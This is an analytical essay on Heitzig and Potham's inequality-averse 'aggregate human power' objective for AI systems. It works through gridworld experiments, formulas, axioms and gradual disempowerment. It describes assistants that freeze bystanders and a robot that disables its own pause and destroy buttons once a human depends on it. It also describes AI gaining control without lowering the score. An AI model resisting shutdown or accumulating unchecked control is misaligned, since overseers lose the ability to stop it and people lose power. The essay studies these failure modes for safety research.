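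In these experiments, the agents whose rewards penalised inequality were also members of the unequal group. An AI system that manages human power would be outside the group, so it wouldn't lose any options of its own by restricting people's. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how reward formulas shape behaviour than about what such a system would do to people.

### Power in a grid with a bystander

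Yang and colleagues did measure power, in a suite of gridworlds called Disempower-Grid, where an assistant serves a user but not a bystander. The user and bystander are simulated people who each walk towards a goal and get a new one whenever they reach it. Boxes can block their way.

Power here means empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and their later position, or how many bits knowing the action gives about the position. Someone who chooses evenly among four free neighbouring cells has 2 bits after one step, while someone with boxes on all four sides has 0 because they stay put whatever they do. Yang and colleagues estimated empowerment by simulating three steps many times for each possible first action. Everyone else moved at random throughout, as did the person after the first step. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if their total empowerment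 over an episode was lower than with an assistant acting at random.

The researchers generated 100 layouts of five by five cells for each of four sets of abilities. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach the goal it inferred. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to help with the user's goal |
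|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives could easily be chance with the two weaker sets of abilities, but not with the two stronger sets. The ability to freeze the bystander for three steps had the largest effect. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The other assistant has less reason to do this, because its estimate of the user's power already assumes that the bystander moves at random. The choice of objective therefore mattered more for more capable assistants, though they were not always more harmful.

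The bystanders lost power in several ways. In one layout, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, and it ended up on the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would never help the user. The bystander in this second case had no less power than at the start, but leaving the box alone counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved it by accident. The percentages therefore depend on the comparison, and might be quite different if the baseline were an assistant that does nothing.

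These experiments test for the harm that inequality aversion is supposed to prevent, where one person gains at another's expense. They don't test for levelling down, because the assistant's objective gave no weight to equality. The percentages are also imperfect evidence about the first problem, because they count any loss to the bystander, whichever person ends up weaker. The program that generates the layouts puts boxes around the user and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's path, so the user may often start out as the weaker of the two. An inequality-averse assistant could then accept some loss to the bystander to free the user.

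Yang and colleagues also tried a simple fix, training the assistant on the sum of the two people's empowerment. In 106 of a separate set of 110 layouts, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Users reached fewer goals and bystanders reached more. But a plain sum has no inequality aversion, so it would still allow Ada to gain at Cleo's expense.

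It is also uncertain how well results for empowerment carry over to individual power as Heitzig and Potham define it. Empowerment counts influence over anything, whether or not it matters for a goal someone might have. A person locked in a room with a thousand lamp settings has almost 10 bits of it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compared empowerment, individual power and a third measure in random environments that last a single step. The scores were correlated, but they agreed on which state was best only about half the time. In Disempower-Grid, the positions on the five-by-five grid are also people's goals, so empowerment and individual power are probably closer there than in general.

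### No test yet with several humans

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which a system trained on an inequality-averse measure of power dealt with more than one human. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot to fetch a key and open a door, and its reward included inequality aversion, with the parameter ξ set to 1. But there was only one person on the grid, so ξ could only affect how the robot weighed more power for that person now against more later, or a safe gain against a risky one.

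The 2026 version of the proposal contains proofs and small worked examples but no experiments. Heitzig and Potham promise a companion paper with empirical tests and say that tests in large environments with real people are badly needed. The work by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, published in November 2026 with Heitzig as a co-author, again involves one robot and one human.

A first test could use a small simulation with at least two people of unequal power. The AI system would need an easy way to weaken the stronger person without helping the other, such as by locking a door that only the stronger person uses. A system trained with a large enough variance penalty should learn to lock the door, while one trained on a strictly increasing score should leave it open. Training one assistant in one Disempower-Grid layout takes about three minutes on a single graphics card, so the experiment would need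 little computing time.

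## An aggregate that always rises with each person's power

No experiments have yet tested Heitzig and Potham's objective with several people, so the best evidence about how it would treat Ada, Ben and Cleo is its formula. The formula never rewards levelling down. But it allows changes in which the strong lose far more power than the weak gain, and at some settings these changes leave almost everybody weak.

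### From one goal to one number

The calculation starts with C, one person's capability to attain one possible goal. Until the person attains the goal, C equals its expected value one step later, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. C is therefore a discounted probability of attaining the goal, calculated by working backwards from the possible endings. With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps has a C of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Heitzig and Potham describe this formula as a pragmatic choice, the simplest of those their axioms for C allow.

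The squares of these capabilities add up to the person's effective options, whose logarithm is their individual power I. Aggregate human power then combines everybody's bits:

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ)).

Each person contributes one term to the sum. The inequality aversion parameter, ξ (xi), can have any positive value in the 2026 version.

With ξ = 1, each person's term is 1 divided by their effective options. The term is 1 for someone with no choice and close to 0 for someone with very many options, so it measures that person's disempowerment. P rises when total disempowerment falls. Heitzig and Potham don't work through the building example, but its numbers follow from the formula. In the unequal state, the total is 1/256 + 1/16 + 1/4 = 0.316, so P is −log₂ 0.316, or 1.66.

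| State | Sum of 1/options | Harmonic mean of options | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal (256, 16 and 4 rooms) | 0.316 | 9.48 | 1.66 |
| Middle (10 rooms each) | 0.300 | 10 | 1.74 |
| Levelled (2 rooms each) | 1.5 | 2 | −0.58 |

The harmonic mean is the number of people divided by the sum. As long as the population stays the same, P ranks states in the same order as this mean. If the population can change, the two rankings can differ, because every extra person adds a positive term to the sum and so lowers P. If Cleo dropped out of the sum, P would rise from 1.66 to 3.91. A designer would therefore need to keep people who die in the sum, as people with no options. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind when the approach is applied on a large scale, and leave them unresolved.

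### Why the terms are exponential

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, which are requirements they think any good aggregate should meet. One is that P must strictly increase with each person's power. Another is independence, which means that if Ben has the same power in two states, his level must not affect which state ranks higher. Together with continuity and equal treatment of everyone, these axioms imply that P depends on a sum of separate terms, one per person. This excludes Sen's measure, in which a person's weight depends on their rank.

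The next axiom concerns delays. Suppose something multiplies everybody's capability for every goal by the same factor, for instance because everything takes a little longer. Everyone then loses the same number of bits, and Heitzig and Potham require that the ranking of states doesn't change. Only three kinds of term pass this test:

- The term can grow in proportion to a person's bits.
- It can grow exponentially with their bits, which favours the strong.
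- It can rise towards a ceiling, with the remaining distance shrinking exponentially. This is the −2^(−ξI) in the formula.

Heitzig and Potham use either of two further axioms to select the third kind of term. Pigou–Dalton requires each additional bit to add less to the score than the one before. The other, which they call limited trade-off, requires that for two equally powerful people, some losses to one cannot be offset by any gain to the other. This requires an upper limit on how much one person can contribute to the score, and only the third kind of term has one.

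A separate axiom, the disempowerment focus, requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave P unchanged. The proof uses it to set the ceiling at zero, but it would also have excluded the first two kinds of term on its own, because under either of them an all-powerful person would outweigh everybody else. So someone who finds the formula too averse to inequality can't fix it just by giving up Pigou–Dalton and limited trade-off. They would have to reject the disempowerment focus or one of the axioms that narrowed the choice to three kinds of term.

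The outer logarithm comes from requiring that, for a single person, power from independent choices adds up. Another axiom allows P to depend only on humans' individual power, so P excludes power held by AI. None of the axioms sets a value for ξ.

### Levelling down always lowers the score

For each person who loses power through levelling down, I falls, so 2^(−ξI) rises. Everyone else's term stays the same, so the sum rises and P, which is minus the logarithm of the sum, falls.

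This holds for every positive ξ, for any number of people, and however much more equal the result is. Unlike a score with a variance penalty, P has no threshold that the designer must stay below. Closing 240 of Ada's rooms, which leaves her with 16 like Ben, lowers P from 1.66 to 1.42. Moving everyone to the levelled state lowers it to −0.58.

The proof doesn't establish how much P falls, and for powerful people it falls very little. Halving Cleo's rooms from 4 to 2 lowers P by 0.84 bits, while halving Ada's from 256 to 128 lowers it by only 0.02 bits. An AI system that maximised P exactly would still avoid halving Ada's rooms if nothing else were at stake, but it would halve them if doing so gave Cleo even a small benefit.

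### How much the strong can lose

With ξ = 1, P is higher in the middle state than in the unequal one. An AI system that maximised P would therefore cut Ada from 256 rooms to 10, and Ben from 16 to 10, to raise Cleo from 4 to 10. It wouldn't do this if everybody ended up with only 9 rooms, because P would then be 1.58, which is lower than in the unequal state.

Smaller gains to Cleo can justify even more lopsided losses. If the AI system could give Cleo a fifth room by closing 237 of Ada's, leaving Ada with 19, P would go up slightly. But nothing the system could do for Ada and Ben would make up for taking one of Cleo's four rooms. Losing the room would raise Cleo's term by 1/3 − 1/4 = 0.083. Ada's and Ben's terms together are only 0.066, so even unlimited options for both of them could not offset that increase.

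A footnote in the 2025 paper gives a milder impression. Heitzig and Potham consider someone who loses one of k options, where k is fairly large. With ξ = 1, another person with k options can offset the loss by gaining two, and a person with 2k options can offset it by gaining five. In general, someone with r times as many options has to gain slightly more than r². That seems reasonable to many people at r = 2, but Ada has 64 times as many options as Cleo, so by this rule she would have to gain slightly more than 64², or 4,096, options to offset Cleo's loss of one. The rule also holds only when the weaker person has many options to begin with, and Cleo doesn't.

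The value of ξ controls all of this. We can see its effect in the number of rooms each person would need in an equal building to give the same P as the unequal state. Economists call this number the equally-distributed equivalent. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024), which studies how large a sacrifice a social ranking can require of one person for the sake of others, uses it as the benchmark when people start out unequal.

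| ξ | Rooms each that would be as good as 256, 16 and 4 |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 25.4 |
| 0.5 | 13.6 |
| 1 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 6.7 |
| 33 | 4.1 |

An AI system would accept any equal state with more rooms per person than the number in the table. At ξ = 33, this includes a building where everyone has 5 rooms. Ada would lose 251 rooms and Ben 11, and Cleo would gain 1. The number stays above Cleo's 4 rooms for every value of ξ, because at 4 rooms or fewer nobody would gain and the change would be levelling down, which always lowers this aggregate.

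A ξ of 33 looks extreme beside the values used elsewhere. *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024) applies the same kind of exponential formula to people's travel distances, and reports that the strength of inequality aversion is typically between 0.5 and 2. It multiplies that number by a scaling factor before using it, so the number isn't on the same scale as ξ. Still, the reason to consider 33 comes from Heitzig and Potham's own aim of protecting a person's last choice, not from common practice.

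### Protecting someone's last choice

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 because it stops the AI system from taking away one person's last binary choice to benefit one other person. In the 2026 version, they extend this to larger groups. They prove that if up to 2^ξ − 1 other people start with 1 bit each, no gains to them can make up for reducing someone from 1 bit to 0.

Before the change, each of the k + 1 people has 1 bit and contributes 2^(−ξ) to the sum, so together they contribute (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). This is at most 1 when k is at most 2^ξ − 1. After the change, the person with no choice contributes 1, and the others still contribute a positive amount, however powerful they have become. So the sum has gone up and P has gone down.

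At ξ = 1, the condition allows only one other person, so the protection fails with two. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are in the levelled state with 2 rooms each, which gives a sum of 1.5. If the AI system confines Cleo to one room and this lets Ada and Ben reach 5 rooms each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4. The lower sum means a higher P, so the system would do it. To prevent this however much Ada and Ben gain, ξ would have to be at least log₂ 3, or about 1.58.

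In general, ξ must be at least log₂(k + 1). This bound grows slowly with the population, but for eight billion people it is about 33.

That requirement applies when everyone else starts with just 1 bit. If they start with more, their terms are smaller, so they have less to gain. The formula implies that if the k others start with b bits each, the protection holds whenever k is at most 2^(ξb) × (1 − 2^(−ξ)).

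| Starting power of the others | Number of others against whom ξ = 1 protects | ξ needed against eight billion others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit (2 options) | 1 | 32.9 |
| 2 bits (4 options) | 2 | 16.4 |
| 4 bits (16 options) | 8 | 8.2 |
| 8 bits (256 options) | 128 | 4.1 |
| 20 bits (about a million options) | 524,288 | 1.7 |

If everybody else had about 34 bits of power, ξ = 1 would be enough for the whole world. That may be a realistic amount, since twelve independent choices among 8 meals already come to 36 bits. But the number of bits depends heavily on how finely the designer divides up people's goals, and Heitzig and Potham note that some goals come in many more variations than others.

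These limits allow for unlimited gains to the others, but with enough people, tiny gains are enough to outweigh one person's loss. Suppose Cleo has 2 rooms and everybody else has 256. With ξ = 1, taking away her last choice adds 1/2 to the sum, while raising somebody else from 256 rooms to 257 subtracts about 0.000015. So the AI system would lock Cleo in if 32,900 people each gained one room that they would hardly notice.

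Raising ξ prevents this but creates the opposite problem. Suppose one person has 2 options, eight billion people have 1,024 each, and ξ is 33. P would rise if the AI system gave the first person a third option by cutting everyone else to 4 options each. Before the change, the first person's term makes up almost the whole sum. Afterwards that term is negligible, and the other eight billion terms add up to slightly less than the first person's term did before, so the sum is smaller and P is higher.

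That outcome is very close to equal disempowerment. The proof above doesn't exclude it, because one person has gained an option and so it isn't levelling down. The value of ξ that fully protects everyone's last choice would also make the system leave almost everyone with very few choices, if that were the only way to help the weakest person.

A conflict like this is hard to avoid. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) shows that two conditions together require giving the worst-off full priority, so that even a tiny gain to them justifies large losses for any number of others. The first condition is that a tiny gain to well-off people, however many there are, can't justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person. The second is that copying the whole population several times over shouldn't change the ranking.

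With a fixed ξ, P passes the copying test and lets tiny gains win. If the designer raises ξ as the population grows, P fails the copying test and approaches the full priority for the weakest given by leximin, the weakest-person rule with tie-breaks. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, look for theories that give the worst-off some priority without making it absolute. P's priority for the worst-off is not absolute at any finite ξ, but at ξ = 33 the difference hardly matters.

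Heitzig and Potham accept that some of their axioms might seem extreme, and single out this result about the last choice. They defend such strong protection by saying that the idea of minimal individual rights can motivate it. Roughly, the idea is that there are a few choices everybody should have, whatever others would gain by taking them away.

The formula fits this idea only partly. A right of this kind would still hold if more people stood to benefit from breaking it, but any fixed ξ stops protecting a person once enough others stand to benefit. The formula also gives the same protection to people whose minimal rights are in no danger. Adding the same number of bits to everyone doesn't change how P ranks states, so the calculation for 1 bit also applies at 20 bits, or about a million options. With ξ = 1, if two people have a million options each, no gain to one can make up for halving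 the other's options, even though someone left with half a million has hardly lost a minimal right.

### When the formula favours concentration

P is so averse to inequality that it usually favours sharing resources equally, but not when a small share is nearly useless. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI system that divides a fixed amount of a resource between two people, where f(m) is the number of bits that a person gets from an amount m. If f is linear or has diminishing returns, an equal split is best. They think a linear f is plausible for money that a person can use to pay others to make independent choices in that person's favour.

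They also tried a more detailed version, in which the world has many yes-or-no features and each belongs to a person who decides it by coin toss unless paid to choose. An equal split was best again, even though the resulting f was not linear and did not have steadily diminishing returns.

The result is different when a larger share is worth disproportionately more. In one of the paper's examples, two people divide 1 unit of a resource, with f(m) = m² and ξ = 1. If they split it equally, each has a quarter of a bit, or about 1.19 effective options, and the two terms add up to 1.68. If one person gets everything, that person has 1 bit and the other has 0, and the terms add up to 1.5. A smaller sum means a higher P, so P is higher when one person gets the whole resource.

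This is consistent with Pigou–Dalton because the totals differ, at 1 bit when power is concentrated and half a bit when it is split equally. It's also consistent with the protection of the last choice, since neither person has a full binary choice to lose under the equal split.

With a small logarithmic term added to f, which makes having nothing extremely bad, the best split gave about 14% to one person and the rest to the other.

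The preference for concentration depends on scarcity. With 2 units to divide and the same f(m) = m², an equal split is the best choice and gives each person 1 bit. With 1 unit, raising ξ to 4 also makes an equal split the best choice, but each person then gets only a quarter of a bit. At ξ = 1, the formula avoids this case of equal disempowerment by ranking highest an outcome that gives one person a real choice and the other none. Whether that is better is debatable, but it shows that the formula can give more weight to the level of power than to equality.

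### Power over time

P describes a single moment, but an AI system has to choose between whole futures. Heitzig and Potham convert the P of each moment back into an amount of disempowerment, 2^(−ηP), give later moments less weight, and add them all up. They raise the total to a power ρ, average over the possible futures, and take minus the logarithm again:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ].

L stands for long-term aggregate human power, E for the average over futures, and γ for the system's own discount factor. A larger η makes the system try harder to avoid moments of especially low power, and a larger ρ makes it more averse to uncertainty.

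L keeps the property of strict increase, so it falls if an action reduces somebody's power at some moment in some possible future and raises nobody's power at any moment in any future. But L can still favour actions that weaken everyone for a while and make up for it later. Take ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, and suppose the only way to move from the unequal state to the middle state is to put everyone in the levelled state first. One step in the levelled state adds 1.18 to the total disempowerment, and staying in the middle state permanently afterwards reduces it by 1.62, so the system would make the move. It would not if the move required two steps in the levelled state. A temporary sacrifice like this can be sensible, as when a landlord closes a building for repairs, but that depends on how well the system predicts the later benefit.

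A less obvious exception is that L can be higher under a plan that leaves everyone worse off over time. Suppose two people each have 20 options today and 40 tomorrow. Under a second plan, one has 19 today and 38 tomorrow, while the other has 38 today and 19 tomorrow. Both people are worse off over the two days under the second plan, assuming that today and tomorrow count about equally. But if η is 2, L is slightly higher under that plan, because total disempowerment is 2 × (1/19 + 1/38)² = 0.01247, compared with (2/20)² + (2/40)² = 0.0125 under the first.

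This happens because L combines people first and moments second. The second plan makes aggregate power the same on both days, and in the formula this outweighs a 5% loss of options for each person. The effect resembles levelling down, but between days rather than between people, who are about equally powerful over the two days under either plan. The effect disappears at η = 1 and is much smaller at η = 1.1, the value in the 2025 experiment, where equalizing the days' aggregate power would outweigh a loss of about half a percent in this example.

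Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that avoids this problem at any η. The system would first combine each person's moments into that person's lifetime power and then combine people, so the result always rises with each person's lifetime power. They chose instead to combine people first at each moment, mostly for pragmatic reasons. That order gives a measure of human power at each moment, which a system can use as a reward in reinforcement learning and which could also be part of a constraint on an AI system with some other aim.

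### Soft maximization and mistaken estimates

The AI system uses soft maximization, which means it chooses actions at random but favors those with higher long-term power, rather than always taking the highest. The probability of an action is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power expected after the action, in bits. Each extra bit of Q multiplies the odds of an action by 2^β, so with β = 5, the value in the 2025 experiment, a one-bit advantage makes an action 32 times as likely.

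Heitzig and Potham have the system choose actions at random rather than always maximize the score, because its model of the world will contain errors and the measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power. A system that pushed the score as high as possible could exploit both flaws. Choosing at random limits this, but it also means that the system will sometimes choose an action that lowers P.

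How often depends on how much P falls. Suppose the system has to choose once between leaving the unequal building alone and making one permanent change for the worse, with ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Change | Fall in P | Probability at β = 5 | Probability at β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve Ada's rooms, to 128 | 0.02 bits | 48% | 35% |
| Cut Ada to 16 rooms | 0.25 bits | 30% | 0.02% |
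| Move everyone to the levelled state | 2.24 bits | 0.04% | practically 0 |

At β = 5, the system very reliably avoids the levelled state, but it is almost as likely to lock half of Ada's rooms as to leave them all open. The probability of harm rises with the number of harmful actions available. If there were nine ways to lock half of her rooms and one way to leave them all open, the system would pick one of the nine 89% of the time. Even with one way to do each, β would have to be about 375 to bring the probability of locking half the rooms down to 1%.

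In a large population, even completely disempowering one person barely changes Q. If eight billion people have 1,024 options each and one of them loses every choice, P falls by about 0.0000002 bits. At β = 5, the probability of doing this rather than not doing it is about 50%. A designer would need a β of roughly 36 million to reduce that probability to 1%.

The 2025 paper contains an alternative that might help, although Heitzig and Potham propose it for a different reason. It divides the differences between actions by the gap between the best and worst available actions. With only two actions, the better one is then about 148 times as likely to be chosen at β = 5, however small the difference. But if a third available action leads to the levelled state, the gap becomes so wide that the system is again about equally likely to halve Ada's rooms or leave them alone.

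A system that plans ahead can account for its own random mistakes. In an example from the 2025 paper, a robot opens a series of boxes containing switches that are useful to a human, but a growing share of the switches would destroy the world. The robot knows that it might press a destructive one by mistake, so at some point it becomes better to stop opening boxes. A lower β makes that point come earlier, but it also makes the robot more likely to open another box by accident. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the system could plan as if its β were low and then act with a higher one.

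Even a system that maximises P exactly can level down by mistake, because the proof against levelling down applies to the power that people have according to the system's model. A small error in the model can make levelling down look like costly redistribution. Suppose the system wrongly predicts that closing half of Ada's rooms will give Cleo a 30% chance of reaching a fifth room. That would raise Cleo's effective options from 4 to 4.09, enough to outweigh Ada's loss of 128 rooms. The system closes the rooms, Cleo gains nothing, and P falls. A larger ξ makes this worse, because an even smaller imagined benefit to Cleo can outweigh the same loss to Ada.

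Estimation errors also matter most for the people with the least power. An error of half an option changes the term of someone with a single option by a third, but hardly changes the term of someone with 100. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham calculated a limit on the error from planning only a certain number of steps ahead. This limit shrinks exponentially as the system looks further ahead, but grows without bound if effective options can get arbitrarily close to zero. They suggest adding 1 to everybody's effective options before calculating P. P then still always rises with each person's power, but ξ must be at least 1.71, instead of 1, to protect one person's last choice against gains to one other person.

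Heitzig and Potham warn that the training of the world model and the choice of possible goals could lead to "wishful thinking", especially about how people behave. They call for thorough, independent attempts to find failures in the whole approach.

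## How power passes to AI systems without changing the score

Heitzig and Potham's aggregate, P, always falls under levelling down, but an axiom they call individualism makes it depend only on the individual power of the humans counted. If Ada, Ben and Cleo can each reach 2 rooms, P is −0.58 whether the rest of the building stands empty or the AI system uses it for its own purposes. An AI system can therefore gain a great deal of control while P stays the same or even rises.

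### Switches that only the robot can read

The supplement to the 2025 paper by Heitzig and Potham gives a small example. A robot faces a row of closed boxes of switches, and each switch controls a separate aspect of the world. A human can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box, and only the robot can read the others. The robot can open boxes, hand over switches and operate the ones it keeps, but it can't talk. The human can't open boxes and can use only the switches the robot hands over.

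Suppose each box holds 10 switches and the human can read the labels on 3 of them. The robot opens each box, hands over those 3 and keeps the other 7. After ten boxes, the human has 30 switches and the robot has 70. If every switch has two positions, the human has 30 bits of power, or about a billion combinations. With one person and ξ = 1, P is also 30. It would still be 30 if the robot had thrown its 70 switches away, or if every box had held a thousand switches that only the robot could read, besides the human's 3.

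The objective doesn't reward the robot for having the 70 switches. The robot keeps them because handing them over takes time and the human couldn't use them, so opening the next box increases human power more. Letting the robot translate the labels might not help much. If translating one label took as long as opening a box and handing over its 3 readable switches, translating would give the human 1 bit in the time a new box would give 3, so the robot would put off translating until it ran out of boxes.

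The robot also has no reason to flip the switches it keeps, since it doesn't know how the human would want them set and flipping them takes time. But in a variant of the example, the robot can get the next box only after flipping all the switches it kept from the last one. It then flips 7 switches per box, changing 7 aspects of the world without the human having any say.

Heitzig and Potham reply that a robot's power may be harmless when human power also grows, which is reasonable for the original example. The human started with nothing and ended up with 30 switches, and nobody had controlled the other 70 aspects of the world before. A rule against the robot holding more switches than the human might have left the human with fewer than 30.

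The conclusion of the 2025 paper applies the same reasoning more widely. It lists a growing power gap between individual humans and AI systems as a possible side effect, but says such effects occur only when they increase aggregate human power, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. This is less convincing, because aggregate human power leaves out what AI systems control. A rise in it means that people can attain more at the moment, but not that they could still do so if the AI system stopped cooperating.

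### Power that depends on the AI system

In the example with the boxes, the human keeps the switches, but human power can also consist entirely of things that an AI system does on request. The formula uses the AI system's expected behaviour to calculate how likely a person is to attain a goal. If the system will open any door that Ada asks for, every room behind those doors counts as reachable for her. With 256 such rooms she has 8 bits, the same as if she had the keys. The AI system controls all the doors in the building, so all of Ada's power depends on it opening them when she asks.

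It makes sense to count help, because someone who can call the fire brigade is better able to save their house than someone who can't, even though the firefighters have to agree to come. A measure that ignored help would also give an AI system no reason to help anyone. But the formula's single number for what Ada can attain doesn't separate what she could do alone from what she can do only while the system cooperates.

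The AI system does have some reason to make its help more secure. Heitzig and Potham prove that, with one perfectly rational person, the system never scores worse by binding itself in advance to the behaviour it would have chosen anyway. It usually scores better, because people can plan around behaviour they can predict. But the benefit comes from removing the person's uncertainty. If Ada already correctly expects the doors to open, a binding commitment adds nothing to her score, even though it would protect her against later changes in the system's behaviour.

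Long-term power, L, covers some of this gap because it includes later moments. If the system's model predicts that some help will end, the later loss of human power lowers L today. The system's own help is harder to account for. Because the system plans to keep helping, it forecasts no loss, and people's reliance on it does not lower the score. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it could break down at any time, which should discourage plans that leave people too dependent on it.

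### Pause and destroy buttons

Dependence also affects whether people can switch an AI system off. Heitzig and Potham consider one human and a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In their numerical example, the human has a baseline power of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, and each working button adds a little. At every step, the robot expects the human to have it paused with probability p and to destroy it with probability q. The robot discounts the future by 1% per step, so the whole future counts for about as much as 100 undiscounted steps.

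The 2026 paper describes the 100 and the 90 as bits, but its formulas and result treat them as effective options, the unit in the 2025 version, so each button adds one option. With ξ and η both equal to 1, the robot leaves the pause button on as long as p is below about 1/11. The button always gives the human one more option, but a pause removes about 10 while it lasts, so the button is worth having if the robot is paused less than roughly a tenth of the time.

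Destruction permanently removes the same 10 options. Over a future worth 100 steps, this is equivalent to losing about 1,000 options for one step, while having the button adds one option per step. The formulas imply that the robot leaves the destroy button on only if q is below about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,200.

These thresholds fall quickly as the human relies more on the robot. The table applies the same formulas to a human who always has 100 options with the robot's help but fewer and fewer without it. The pause column assumes the destroy button is off, and the destroy column assumes pauses are very rare.

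| Options without the robot | Pause button stays on if the chance of a pause per step is below | Destroy button stays on if the chance of destruction per step is below |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9.2% | 0.08% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |

The 2025 version was more reassuring. Heitzig and Potham reported that, with p and q both equal to 1%, the robot would disable both buttons only if the human would have about one option left without it. The formulas in the 2026 version put that limit at about 49 options. Even a robot that doubled what the human could do would then have a reason to make itself impossible to switch off. If the numbers were bits, so that the robot's help multiplied the human's options by about a thousand, it would disable the pause button once p passed 0.1%.

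The example also leaves out the main reason for having an off switch, which is to pause an AI system when it is doing something people don't like. In the robot's model, nothing goes wrong with the robot and the human presses the buttons at random. Pausing therefore never prevents harm, and a button's only value is the one extra thing it lets the human do. A model that included failures would give the button more value.

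*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process for whole societies. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, people need still more AI to keep up. They still have an off switch, but using it becomes more and more harmful, and eventually impractical, because stopping the systems would cut off people's livelihoods. In Heitzig and Potham's example, the robot disables the switch, and this increases human power as the formula measures it.

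### Who is in the count

P can also change when the population being counted changes. When Cleo drops out of the unequal state, P rises from 1.66 to 3.91, exactly as much as it would if she were given unlimited power. In both cases her term disappears from the sum, and P depends on nothing else about her.

Counting the dead prevents the most obvious abuse, which is to raise P by letting people with little power die. A dead person has no choices and therefore 0 bits, which adds 1 to the sum. If Cleo died, the sum would rise to 1 + 1/16 + 1/256 = 1.07 and P would fall from 1.66 to −0.09, so an AI system that maximised P would have a strong reason to keep her alive.

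But a living person with no choices also contributes 1. If Cleo were already confined to a single room, her death would not change P, and the only reason to keep her alive would be that she might regain some options later. In the 2025 version, individual power can even fall below zero. Someone who will end up with one of four outcomes purely by chance has 4 × (¼)² = ¼ of an effective option, or −2 bits. Heitzig and Potham assign a person in a permanent coma one option, or 0 bits, so taken literally, the coma would be an improvement. The 2026 version avoids this by always counting a person's current situation as one attained goal, which keeps individual power at 0 or above.

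Births are harder to deal with than deaths. If a fourth person joined the middle state and could also reach 10 rooms, the extra term would lower P from 1.74 to 1.32, so the AI system would have a reason to prevent births. A designer could freeze the list at the people alive today, but then people born later would not be counted, and the system could take their rooms to benefit those on the list. The designer could instead list every possible future person from the start and treat them as having no options until they are born. Each birth would then replace a term of 1 with a smaller one, and the system would have a reason to bring about as many births as it could.

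In their caveat about large-scale use, Heitzig and Potham mention "issues with population ethics and the identification of who counts as human". Identifying who counts as human matters even if nobody is born or dies. If the AI system's own model of the world determines who is human, then misclassifying Cleo as non-human raises P by 2.25 bits even though nothing has happened to her, and anything she loses afterwards no longer lowers P.

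### Gradual disempowerment

AI systems could end up with most of the control in a society without any of them trying to seize it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and all three need human labour and thinking to function. Kulveit and colleagues consider the second reason more important, though it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

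People can buy things mainly because they can do useful work. If AI systems do the work instead, the money no longer goes to workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what people want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can protest or refuse orders. States that live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and a state that lived off AI profits could go the same way. Culture has also had a natural limit, because beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. AI systems that can create and spread ideas themselves would remove that limit. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls this point about culture particularly good.

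The three areas also affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

For each area, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people remain well off and may get richer, but a shrinking share of what happens depends on them. In the absolute case, they struggle to afford necessities or lose basic freedoms. P would fall in the absolute case, because people could no longer attain goals such as food, housing and free movement. In the relative case, P might well rise every year. The human with 30 switches resembles the relative case, with more power than before but less than half of the total.

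The state could respond to mass unemployment by paying everyone an income out of AI profits. If the income matched people's old wages, they could buy everything they bought before, and P would be about the same. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state, which previously depended on its citizens' taxes, would then have economic leverage over them because they would depend on it for their income.

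P also counts only what people can attain as individuals, while much of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues worry about is collective. Suppose the only two goals are a win for party A and a win for party B in an election. Each party has an even chance, whatever any one voter does. A voter's two capabilities are then about ½ each, and their squares add up to ½ of an effective option. If an AI system decided in advance that party A would win, the capabilities would be 1 and 0, which makes 1 effective option. Every voter's individual power would go up, because the formula gives a higher value when the outcome is more certain and one vote makes almost no difference. Counting the current situation as an attained goal, as the 2026 version does, makes the increase smaller but doesn't remove it. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could also measure the power of groups and base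 P on that, but they don't develop the idea.

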